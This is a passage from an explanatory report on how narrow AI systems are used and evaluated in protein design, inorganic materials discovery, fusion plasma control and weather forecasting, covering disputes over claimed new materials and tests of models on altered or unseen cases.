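The experiment does not separate these causes. The successful training set was almost three times the size of the two that failed, and the researchers did not compare sets of equal size. Training on a random 160,000 of the new pairs would show how much of the gain came from better matching.

ESMFold also had two roles, helping to select the new training data and then scoring the finished models. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models learning which sequences ESMFold folds confidently, which would resemble the drift towards a verifier that Yi and colleagues described. The scores are computed, so only laboratory tests could establish whether the proteins are actually more likely to fold.

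Proteína-Atomística's gain in diversity is more convincing than its gain in pass rate. The pass rate rose by only a few percentage points, while the number of distinct shapes among the designs that passed the ESMFold check rose by 73%. A laboratory that can test only a few dozen candidates would benefit from the wider choice.

### Altered binding sites

Many uses of proteins depend on what they bind to. Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein, and newer models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the positions of the protein and the molecule together. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 Å of their measured position in a standard test, compared with 38% for the best earlier machine-learning method.

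Masters and colleagues then tested whether four of these predictors would respond correctly to changes in the pocket. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for many processes in cells. They tried three different ways of altering all the amino acids in contact with the ATP.

In one version, they replaced each of these amino acids with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything that had held the ATP in place. All four predictors still put the ATP in nearly the same position in the pocket. In another, they filled the pocket with bulky amino acids that should have forced the ATP out. Some predictors moved it, but two left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size or chemistry, and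 the predictors again mostly left the ATP where it was.

The predictors might have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data, so the researchers repeated the test on a complex outside that data, the enzyme MEK1 with a drug-like molecule. Three of the four predictors placed the molecule almost correctly in the unaltered protein and put it in nearly the same position after every alteration. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, never placed it correctly.

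A larger test of AlphaFold 3 alone applied the same alterations to 285 complexes. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of molecules correctly in the unaltered proteins and still placed 42% to 52% in the original position after the alterations. High confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the pocket could still hold the molecule.

The test is somewhat unfair because the predictors have to put the molecule somewhere even if it would not bind at all. Masters and colleagues also inferred the expected result from chemistry rather than measuring the altered proteins. But the molecule would almost certainly not fit in a pocket full of bulky amino acids, and a useful predictor would at least have reported low confidence.

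The predictors did respond to some changes in the small molecule. The researchers took a sugar that binds to another enzyme and added methyl groups, which make it bulkier and remove the hydrogen bonds that hold it. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the enzyme's pocket after the first addition. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the pocket after the last addition.

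These failures matter for design because designers change binding sites on purpose. If a filter gives the same result for a working pocket and a ruined one, a designer cannot use it to decide which changes to make. The filter may still be useful for checking the overall fold, which the predictors reproduced accurately in these tests.

### Whether more measurements would help

The predictors may have lacked the right training examples. A PDB entry that shows a molecule in a pocket comes from an experiment in which the molecule bound, so the archive contains little information about molecules that do not bind. A model can do well on such data by recognising the type of protein and placing the molecule where similar proteins usually hold it. That shortcut fails when researchers destroy the pocket but leave the rest of the protein unchanged.

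Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, provide evidence on both sides. They tested a version of Boltz-1 on GPCRs, a large group of receptors in cell membranes that many drugs act on, using 253 measured complexes from receptor families absent from its training data. The model predicted the main part of the receptors accurately, with an average error of 1.44 Å, but its top-ranked position for the small molecule was within 2.5 Å of the measured position in only 37% of cases.

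Many GPCRs have a main pocket and other, less common binding sites. The model often placed molecules in the main pocket when they belonged elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of the other sites.

Boltz-2 came out during the study. It had been trained on more recent measurements than the earlier version, including measurements of 73 of the 253 test complexes. It was more accurate overall, but most of the improvement was on those 73, and it was not significantly better on the other 180. The additional measurements had improved its predictions for complexes in its training data without noticeably improving those for new ones, although Boltz-2 also differed from the earlier version in other ways.

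Missing examples do not seem to be the whole problem, because Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend toward better predictions on complexes that resembled Boltz's training data. The model was sometimes very accurate on unfamiliar receptors and molecules, and sometimes wrong on familiar ones. When the researchers added the partner protein that an active receptor binds inside the cell, the predicted receptors became more accurate, but the positions of the small molecules did not.

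Programs that calculate physical forces corrected many of the errors without any new structures. Zhang and colleagues took 84 cases in which Boltz had found roughly the right pocket but placed the molecule incorrectly within it. One program tried new positions in a rigid receptor and recovered 29 of the cases. A second, which also lets the receptor adjust its shape, recovered 16 more. They counted a case as recovered if any of the program's top five suggestions was close to the measured position, so a team without that measurement would still have to choose among the five.

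Most of the authors work at Schrödinger, which makes the physics programs, so independent tests would carry more weight. Still, the result suggests that Boltz and the physics programs complement each other. Boltz quickly predicts a plausible receptor structure, which would be very slow to calculate from physical forces alone, and the physics programs model those forces, which Boltz had not reliably learned from structures.

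The researchers chose among the suggestions by using another program to calculate how strongly a series of related molecules should bind, then comparing the results with laboratory measurements. They applied this program to 14 series for which it had worked well with measured structures. Five series had a structure that both placed the molecule correctly and reproduced the measured binding strengths before the physics programs refined Boltz's predictions, and 13 had one afterwards.

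A wrong structure can pass even this check. In one series, Boltz had placed the molecule back to front, but the calculated binding strengths still agreed well with the measurements because the molecules differed only in a symmetrical middle section. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing molecules that vary in several places. This requires more laboratory measurements, but measuring how strongly a molecule binds usually takes much less work than determining a new structure.

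## New materials: prediction, automated synthesis and disputed discoveries

Protein designers can order DNA for a chosen sequence and have cells attempt to make the protein. Chemists have no such general method for inorganic crystals, which include most ceramics, battery electrodes and semiconductors. For each crystal, they have to find out which powders to mix and how to heat them, then identify what they have made. Narrow AI systems can now help choose which crystal to make and help with each of these steps.

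Two projects published in November 2023 reported using such systems to find many new materials, but chemists who examined the results disputed both sets of discoveries. GNoME predicted crystals by computer, and A-Lab used robots to make computer-predicted crystals.

### How GNoME searched for crystals

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is a Google DeepMind system built around density functional theory (DFT), a standard method for calculating a material's energy. An exact quantum calculation would have to follow every electron in the crystal, which would take far too much computation. DFT instead uses the overall density of electrons and approximates how they affect one another. It is still too slow to run on every conceivable crystal, so GNoME uses a neural network to estimate the energies DFT would calculate.

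Programs generate the candidates in two ways. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* describes one, which replaces some of the elements in known crystals with similar ones. The other starts from a chemical formula. If the network rates the formula as promising, a program tries random arrangements of its atoms. The network discards most candidates, and the researchers use DFT to calculate the energies of the rest. They then add these energies to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. According to *EmpireDB* (2024), the first training set contained about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations.

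In this work, a crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, with the pure elements set at 0. A candidate A₃B is stable if its energy is lower than that of a mixture of AB and leftover A. Half of the atoms in that mixture belong to AB, so its energy is −0.5 eV per atom. A₃B would therefore be stable at −0.6 but unstable at −0.4, even though −0.4 is lower than the energy of the pure elements. Researchers call the line of lowest available energies the convex hull and measure instability as energy above the hull.

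Each discovery can lower the hull and make other candidates unstable. Suppose A₇B has an energy of −0.27 eV. If AB is the only known compound, the competing mixture has an energy of −0.25 eV, so A₇B looks stable. Once A₃B is discovered at −0.6 eV, a mixture of A₃B and A reaches −0.30 eV, and A₇B is no longer stable. The gap is only 0.03 eV, so a network could predict the energy of A₇B to within 0.04 eV and still be wrong about its stability. For this reason, *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) treats accuracy on energy and accuracy on stability separately.

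The moving hull also explains why DeepMind gave two totals. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. In a presentation, Aykol (2024), also of Google DeepMind, describes the 2.2 million as stable with respect to the Materials Project. About 380,000 were still on the hull after the researchers updated it with GNoME's own finds. Earlier searches had found about 48,000 stable crystals, according to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which introduced GNoME.

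### What "stable" leaves out

The DFT step corrects the network's mistakes, but nothing in the loop corrects DFT's. The calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero in which every atom has a fixed place. Many real crystals are disordered, meaning that two elements share the same kind of position at random. Heat favours disorder, because what matters at a temperature T is the free energy

F = E − TS

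where E is the energy and S, the entropy, grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. At absolute zero the second term vanishes.

One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, shows how much this can matter. The prediction puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. If the two elements mixed at random, entropy would lower the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared position (k is Boltzmann's constant), or 0.076 eV at 1,000 °C. Two of every five atoms occupy such positions, so the ordered crystal would need an energy advantage of more than 0.03 eV per atom to be more stable at that temperature. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) think it virtually certain that the two elements would mix. The result would have the same structure as a known compound.

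Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten of the 384,870 entries in GNoME's list of stable crystals at random and found a known structure that matched each one. The sample is small, but if only three quarters of the list had such matches, all ten would match about 6% of the time. A match does not mean that anyone had made the exact compound, and one entry impressed them as a new combination of elements in a well-known family of alloys. They also counted 41,667 entries, about 11% of the list, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Overall, they found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

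Some entries looked wrong for a different reason. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than the usual rules of chemistry allow, and its predicted structure contains whole fluorine molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that DFT deals poorly with elements that are normally gases. If so, this is overoptimisation against an error in DFT instead of one in the network.

Knowing a crystal's correct energy is not enough for a chemist to work out how to make it. Schlesinger and Bartel (2026) note that energy above the hull is the most common filter for choosing what to make, and that researchers lack extensive records of failed syntheses. A model trained on published successes has few examples of crystals that should form but do not.

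### A-Lab

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was an attempt to automate making and testing materials. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose targets from the Materials Project that were calculated with DFT to be on the hull or within 0.01 eV of it, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. They excluded rare, toxic and radioactive elements and anything likely to react with air. From the 146 remaining candidates, they selected those whose ingredients they could easily get.

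For each target, a model trained on 33,343 recipes from published papers used similar materials to generate up to five sets of ingredients. Another model predicted the heating temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. A neural network compared the pattern with those of possible products. Another program then adjusted a model of each suspected crystal until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

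A-Lab counted an attempt as a success if the target made up more than half of the sample. Otherwise, another program used the failed attempts to plan new ones. For instance, attempts to make CaFe₂P₂O₉ had produced intermediate compounds so stable that turning them into the target released only 0.008 eV per atom. The program found a route through a different intermediate, whose conversion to the target released 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

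Chemistry World (2024) reported the original paper's claim that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. At that rate, trying each of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals once would take about 50 years, so even an automated laboratory depends heavily on the right choice of targets.

### How known compounds passed as new ones

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product, including two that had needed human help. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

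| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| A known disordered compound existed, and nothing showed that the sample was ordered | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

For Mg₃NiO₄, the Materials Project predicted a crystal with magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern. The measured pattern lacked those peaks, and the A-Lab team had fitted it with a disordered structure instead. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the width of the mixture's repeating unit changes almost linearly with composition, from 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide. A three-to-one mixture should therefore measure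 0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 ≈ 4.203 Å, and A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 Å.

In other cases the X-ray test could not have settled the question. Five of the claimed compounds were lead antimony oxides in which another metal replaced some of the antimony. One of these metals was tin, which has 50 electrons to antimony's 51. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the ordered and disordered forms of the tin compound have almost identical patterns. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five compounds in the 1980s.

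The mistake began in the database and affected every later step. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound appeared there as a material that nobody had made. A-Lab simulated the X-ray pattern of this ordered version and trained its neural network to recognise it. When the robots made the known disordered compound, its pattern was often close enough to count as a match, and A-Lab stopped work on that target. The researchers counted the result as a success, and took their overall success rate as evidence that DFT can identify materials people can make. These results don't support that claim, because a laboratory should be able to make a compound that chemists have already made, whether or not the prediction of an ordered version was right.

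A-Lab's X-ray measurements were an external check because no model could influence them. Their interpretation was less independent, since the pattern to look for came from the same calculations that had proposed the target. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have made a new material should also try to explain the data with known ones, and prefer the known ones if they fit equally well. Susan Latturner, a chemist outside the dispute, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication, but that for now a knowledgeable person has to determine what such a laboratory has made.

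Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* explaining that they had meant the compounds were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand, in work that reviewers checked, and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes but called the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets. The paper's title, which originally included the phrase *accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

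The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. Part of the remaining disagreement is over definition, since the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success and Leeman and colleagues do not count it as the predicted material. They also had to work from data extracted from published graphs, so their fits are less precise than fits to the original measurements. The lower precision matters for the badly fitting patterns, but not for whether chemists had already reported a compound.

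In the corrected results, recipes from the component that learned from papers produced 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds, and the component that planned from failed attempts improved the yield of nine targets, six of them from zero. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relation between how stable DFT predicted a target to be and whether A-Lab could make it. However, all but seven of the targets counted as stable, so the test covered a narrow range of stability.

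Failed experiments also exposed errors in the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, a common compound that DFT places 0.12 eV above the hull. If the calculation had the correct stability for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer count as stable. The team could recognise this error because LaMnO₃ was familiar and easy to identify.

### MatterGen's target and the measured result

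GNoME generates many crystals and filters them, whereas newer models try to generate a crystal with a chosen property directly. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) introduced one such model, Microsoft's MatterGen, in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*. It starts from random elements and positions and refines them in small steps, much as RFdiffusion does for protein backbones. The researchers trained it on about 608,000 computed structures. To steer it towards materials that resist compression, they trained it further on 5,000 structures with a calculated bulk modulus, the standard measure of that resistance.

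Most of MatterGen's tests used DFT to evaluate its crystals. Three quarters of them were within 0.1 eV of the hull, which Zeni and colleagues counted as stable, but this limit is ten times looser than A-Lab's, and only 3% were below the hull. In a comparison in Microsoft's *MatterGen*, a search of known materials levelled off at about 40 candidates with a bulk modulus above 400 gigapascals (GPa), while MatterGen found more than 100 within 175 DFT calculations. These figures show that MatterGen can find crystals that score well in DFT calculations. It also reproduced more than 2,000 experimentally confirmed structures that were absent from its training data, which is better evidence that its crystals can exist.

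The researchers also had one design made, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆). The sample was disordered, and they described it as a disordered version of the design.

| | Bulk modulus |
|---|---|
| Target given to MatterGen | 200 GPa |
| Measured in the sample | 169 GPa |
| Reported for the known compound TaCrO₄ | 181 GPa |

The measured value is within 20% of the target, as Zeni and colleagues say. However, *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that the sample was not a new material. Chemists had described TaCrO₄, which has the same structure but equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, in 1971. That compound was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, and three ordered versions of it were in the training data. Juelsholt refitted the X-ray pattern and estimated that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms,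 compared with 33% in the design and 50% in TaCrO₄. The original fit had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated composition. He cautions that his own figure may also be wrong and recommends measuring the sample again.

Nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed, so the dispute is partly about whether a new ratio of the same metals makes a new material. Juelsholt accepts that it could, if the ratio gave a better property. But the older compound resists compression more than the new one, and its value of 181 GPa is closer to the measured result than the target was. Zeni and colleagues had anticipated the problem of disorder and written a program to match ordered structures with disordered ones. They gave it 117,652 known disordered structures, yet the sample still passed as new.

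Other chemists have had the same difficulty making predicted compounds. *From Database to Diffractometer*, a 2026 conference talk, describes a survey of candidates from three large databases. Some formed as predicted, but others failed, often because of competing disordered compounds or gaps in the data that made a candidate look more stable than it was.

The available results suggest that general language models have not made specialist models unnecessary for computational work on materials. 24 Chasa's *Китайски олекотен AI агент позволява на изкуствения интелект не само да мисли* reported in September 2026 that MatBrain, a pair of small models for materials research, improved overall prediction accuracy by 66% over larger models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Those are no longer the strongest general models, and predicting accurately is different from making a material that works.

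### Laboratories that measure the property itself

Some newer laboratories avoid A-Lab's main difficulty by measuring the property they are meant to improve. PoLARIS, which researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University described in May 2026, makes lead-free crystals a few billionths of a metre thick in tiny flowing droplets. It measures the light from each sample and uses the result to choose the next recipe. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and made the crystals brighter. Even if the program is wrong about why a recipe works, the next measurement can still show whether the crystals have improved.

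A team led by Yu Zou has used the same approach to search for heat-resistant alloys. Its laboratory searched among the roughly 5,000 possible mixtures of nickel, cobalt and chromium in steps of 1%. According to Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają sześć nowych stopów do druku 3D. Wymyślił im je komputer* (2026), it identified six promising alloys in a few weeks. One, with 62% cobalt, 26% chromium and 12% nickel, kept its hardness at high temperature about 4.5% better than Inconel 625, a widely used commercial alloy. No large dataset existed for these alloys, so the learning program learned from its own experiments.

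Both sets of measurements came from the laboratories that made the materials, so they are weaker evidence than results that another group has repeated. The same caution applies to Radical AI, whose chief science officer is Ceder. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company's laboratory can make and analyse more than 25 alloys a day.

Measuring the property directly works best when people have already narrowed the problem. Scientists chose the starting materials for PoLARIS and the property it should improve, and Zou's team chose the three metals. The programs then searched proportions, temperatures or times within those limits. They did not have to decide whether a sample was new to science, which was a problem for A-Lab and MatterGen. A good score also does not prove that a material is useful, because an alloy that stays hard in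 a short laboratory test may still crack after years in a jet engine.

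## Fusion and weather: learned models in place of costly simulation

Fusion researchers can run far fewer experiments than A-Lab, which could run about 21 a day, and an experiment that goes wrong can damage the machine. They can simulate the plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place, but simulations of its most dangerous behaviour are too slow to run in bulk, so surrogate models are attractive. It is easier to tell what such a model has learned in weather forecasting, because researchers have decades of records and can test the model on events they left out of its training.

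### A network that practised on another network

A tokamak holds its ring of plasma with magnetic fields. In a tearing instability, the field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect in a different pattern. The plasma loses energy and may then collapse completely, which physicists call a disruption. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage the inside of ITER, the large international tokamak now under construction. Operators want high pressure because it produces more fusion power, but raising it tends to cause tearing.

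Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used two neural networks to avoid tearing on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. One network predicts tearing, and the other learned to steer the plasma by training on those predictions, because calculating tearing from physics takes far too long to do during an experiment.

Seo, Conlin and colleagues had introduced the predictor a year earlier in *Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak*. They trained it on 8,505 shots, or runs of the machine, from 2011 to 2022. Its inputs include five measurements at 33 points between the plasma's centre and edge: electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, pressure, and the safety factor, which describes how tightly the magnetic field lines twist. The other inputs are 11 proposed settings, such as heating power and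 plasma shape. The network predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds later, along with a "tearability" score between 0 and 1.

Given one moment that precedes tearing and one that does not, the predictor scores the first higher about 91% of the time. A high score means that the plasma is vulnerable, but tearing also needs a small disturbance to set it off. The predictor could not be perfect, because its inputs do not show when a disturbance will come. In one shot, the score stayed close to 1 for more than a second before tearing began.

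The second network receives the same five sets of measurements and controls only two things. One is the total power of the particle beams that heat the plasma, and the other is the triangularity of the plasma's upper half, meaning how far its D-shaped cross-section departs from an oval. Its reward R depends on the predicted pressure β (scaled to allow for the strength of the magnetic field, among other things), the predicted tearability T and a threshold k:

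R = β if T < k

R = k − T otherwise

Suppose the threshold k is 0.5. A pressure of 2.0 with a tearability of 0.4 earns a reward of 2.0. If the controller adds beam power and reaches a pressure of 2.2 with a tearability of 0.6, the reward drops to −0.1. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure only while the predicted risk stays below the threshold.

In each round of practice, a program picked a set of measurements at random from real experiments, the controller chose its two settings, and the predictor estimated the outcome 25 milliseconds ahead. Because each round started from real measurements, small errors could not accumulate over a long chain of predictions. The researchers also kept the settings within the range that DIII-D uses for this kind of experiment. These limits left the controller little room to search for the predictor's mistakes, the behaviour Hobson worried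 about in simulated reactors.

They then tested it on DIII-D, under conditions similar to those planned for ITER, where tearing is especially likely:

| Control of the shot | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, with a target pressure of 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional, with a target pressure of 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
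| Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned, with radio-frequency heating added | Machine lost control of the plasma current at 3.1 seconds, later disruption |

With k at 0.5, the controller also achieved a higher pressure over the whole shot than the cautious conventional run. The run at 0.2, the most cautious setting, failed because the training had left out a minimum beam power that operators had set for another reason. The predictor gave 300 milliseconds' warning and the controller tried to cut the power, but it was already at that minimum. In the last run, the fault in the plasma current was unrelated to the learned controller, which brought the predicted risk back down after a brief spike.

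The controller succeeded on a real machine, but only in a handful of shots, and Seo and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Those shots provided an external check, which was whether the plasma survived. Some of the supporting figures are less independent than they look. In a calculation with 1,000 recorded plasma states, for instance, the controller reduced the tearability in 98.6% of the unstable ones, but the predictor used to score this test had also been used to train the controller.

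People set the reward and the threshold and chose what to control. Conventional software translated the network's two commands into magnet currents and power for eight beams. Neither network is close to general, and the predictor has only 12,086 adjustable parameters.

### A controller trained on equations

Physicists can calculate a plasma's shape much faster than its tendency to tear. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center took advantage of this to train a controller for TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes how the controller learned to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It trained in a conventional simulator that solves the equation for the balance between the magnetic force on the plasma and the plasma's pressure. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running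 in parallel, training usually took one to three days.

Instead of modeling how heat and electric current spread through the plasma, the simulator uses simple curves with a few adjustable numbers. The researchers varied these numbers at random between practice runs, within ranges taken from experiments, and did not reveal them to the controller, so it had to find a way of steering that worked for all of them. They also simulated delays and noise in the sensors. If the plasma entered conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, the run ended with a large penalty. This gave the neural network a reason to stay where the simulation was accurate, which Hobson had expected it to lack.

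The controller then worked on TCV without further adjustment. In a test that took the plasma through a series of changes, its typical error was 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in its current, well within the goals of 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but with much more design work.

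They had considered learning from TCV's past shots instead, but saw that this would not work for new plasma shapes, which have few or no recordings. The simulator could represent two plasmas because the same force balance applies to both. But it assumes that the plasma is identical all the way round the ring, so it cannot represent the tearing that DIII-D's predictor learned from recordings.

### New plasma models and new machines

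Later work has used both approaches. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) extends learned magnetic control to DIII-D. It also cites a 2024 project that built a model of plasma behaviour from data in order to train a magnetic controller for the Chinese tokamak HL-3. DeepMind released the code of a plasma simulator called TORAX in May 2024, according to an updated version of its *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). *PanoMHD* (2026), which aims at a broader learned model of plasma behaviour for use in control, says research has concentrated on predicting disruptions and tearing because these threaten the machine most.

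A controller can also speed up the planning of experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one to start up a plasma in a simulation of EAST, another Chinese tokamak. The controller has to raise the current and density while the plasma grows, then move the plasma off the wall into a diverted configuration, in which magnetic fields define its edge. Designers normally retune a controller for each plan they want to try, but this one accepts any plan within a certain range, so trying a new plan takes a single simulation.

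In 1,024 simulated start-ups, the controller formed a diverted plasma in 86% of cases but kept it to the end of the 1.2-second run in only 58%, and in only 28% of cases with target currents in the highest third. Adishchev and colleagues believe some of those targets are impossible without extra heating. If so, the failures would be useful information for a designer. But a weak controller would produce the same failures, and the test does not show which explanation is correct.

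Nearly every version of the controller the researchers trained also stretched the plasma much faster around the transition than the plan required. They argue that this makes the transition smoother and more stable, but it could equally be a quirk of the simulator or a result of the large reward for completing the transition. Only a test on EAST would show which explanation is right, and so far the controller has run only in simulation.

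A physics simulator is easier to adapt to a new tokamak than a predictor trained on past shots. The simulator used for EAST can represent any tokamak once someone specifies its coils, walls and sensors, and Degrave and colleagues suggest using their method to evaluate machines before they are built. A learned predictor needs recordings, and each tokamak makes them with its own instruments. Ferreira (2023), in *Disruption Prediction in Fusion Devices through Feature Extraction and Logistic Regression*, describes a competition to predict disruptions on one tokamak, C-Mod, using training data mostly from two others. He found that it was important to choose relevant signals and relevant features of those signals. A person made that choice, which required some understanding of what the three machines had in common.

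This problem is acute for ITER. Seo and colleagues expect its sensors and controls to be less flexible than DIII-D's, and say researchers will need to develop new control strategies for it. They trained their predictor on many shots in which the plasma tore or disrupted, and nobody wants to collect thousands of such examples on ITER.

### Forecasting storms missing from the training data

An AI weather model simulates the atmosphere by predicting its state six or twelve hours ahead, then using that prediction as the input for the next step. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, usually using data from 1979 onward. They can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional forecasting programs and are often more accurate.

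A model could forecast the weather by learning how the atmosphere works or by learning which patterns usually follow which. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary weather. To separate them, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong cyclones from a model's training data and tested whether it could still forecast them. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

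The researchers used FourCastNet, an AI model that outsiders can train from scratch, and prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. For one version, they removed every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa. This cut a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they made another version by removing a quarter of the data at random but keeping all the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the model on each version, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

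| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All, with the full data | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| All, but with the data cut by a quarter | About the same |
| None | Far too weak, with pressures barely below 980 hPa |
| None from the western Pacific | Storms there intensified, and many passed 970 hPa |
| None from the North Atlantic | Storms there intensified, and many passed 970 hPa |

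The models trained without strong cyclones could follow a storm's track and predict the first day of its strengthening. Once the real storm passed the highest intensity in their training data, the predicted storm almost stopped strengthening. When the forecast started from a storm already beyond that intensity, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

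Nothing in the output indicated a problem. These models were as accurate as the others on global weather and weaker cyclones, so the standard measures would not have exposed the failure either.

The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. They draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and the relation between pressure and wind differs between the two. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, because they work in the same way. For three of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, the model trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as one trained on all the data. Similar physics mattered more than a similar location or a similar value of any single measurement.

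Missing physics might seem to explain the failure. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the wind V at a distance r from a cyclone's centre approximately satisfies

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, g is gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the centre and a latitude of 20 degrees, a wind of 25 metres per second requires this surface to slope by about 1.4 metres per kilometre. A wind of 50 metres per second requires about 5.4. A forecaster who knew the equation could work out the second case after seeing only the first.

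FourCastNet had not learned the equation. Its forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The version trained on the full data still predicted strong storms fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the other version failed mainly because it lacked examples of such storms, and that imposing this one equation might not fix the problem.

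The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of weather. According to the paper, the result should apply to newer models because they learn in much the same way, but retraining them would take much more computation. Each of the 25 models in this study took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

### Later tests of extreme weather

In April 2024, Dubai had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the 12-hour maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data for that area. Two newer AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the storm but put the rainfall below the old maximum. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute the successes to what the models had learned from similar, equally wet storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.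 They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. They did not retrain the models without those other storms, so this explanation is less certain than the cyclone result. A conventional physics-based model also forecast the rain well.

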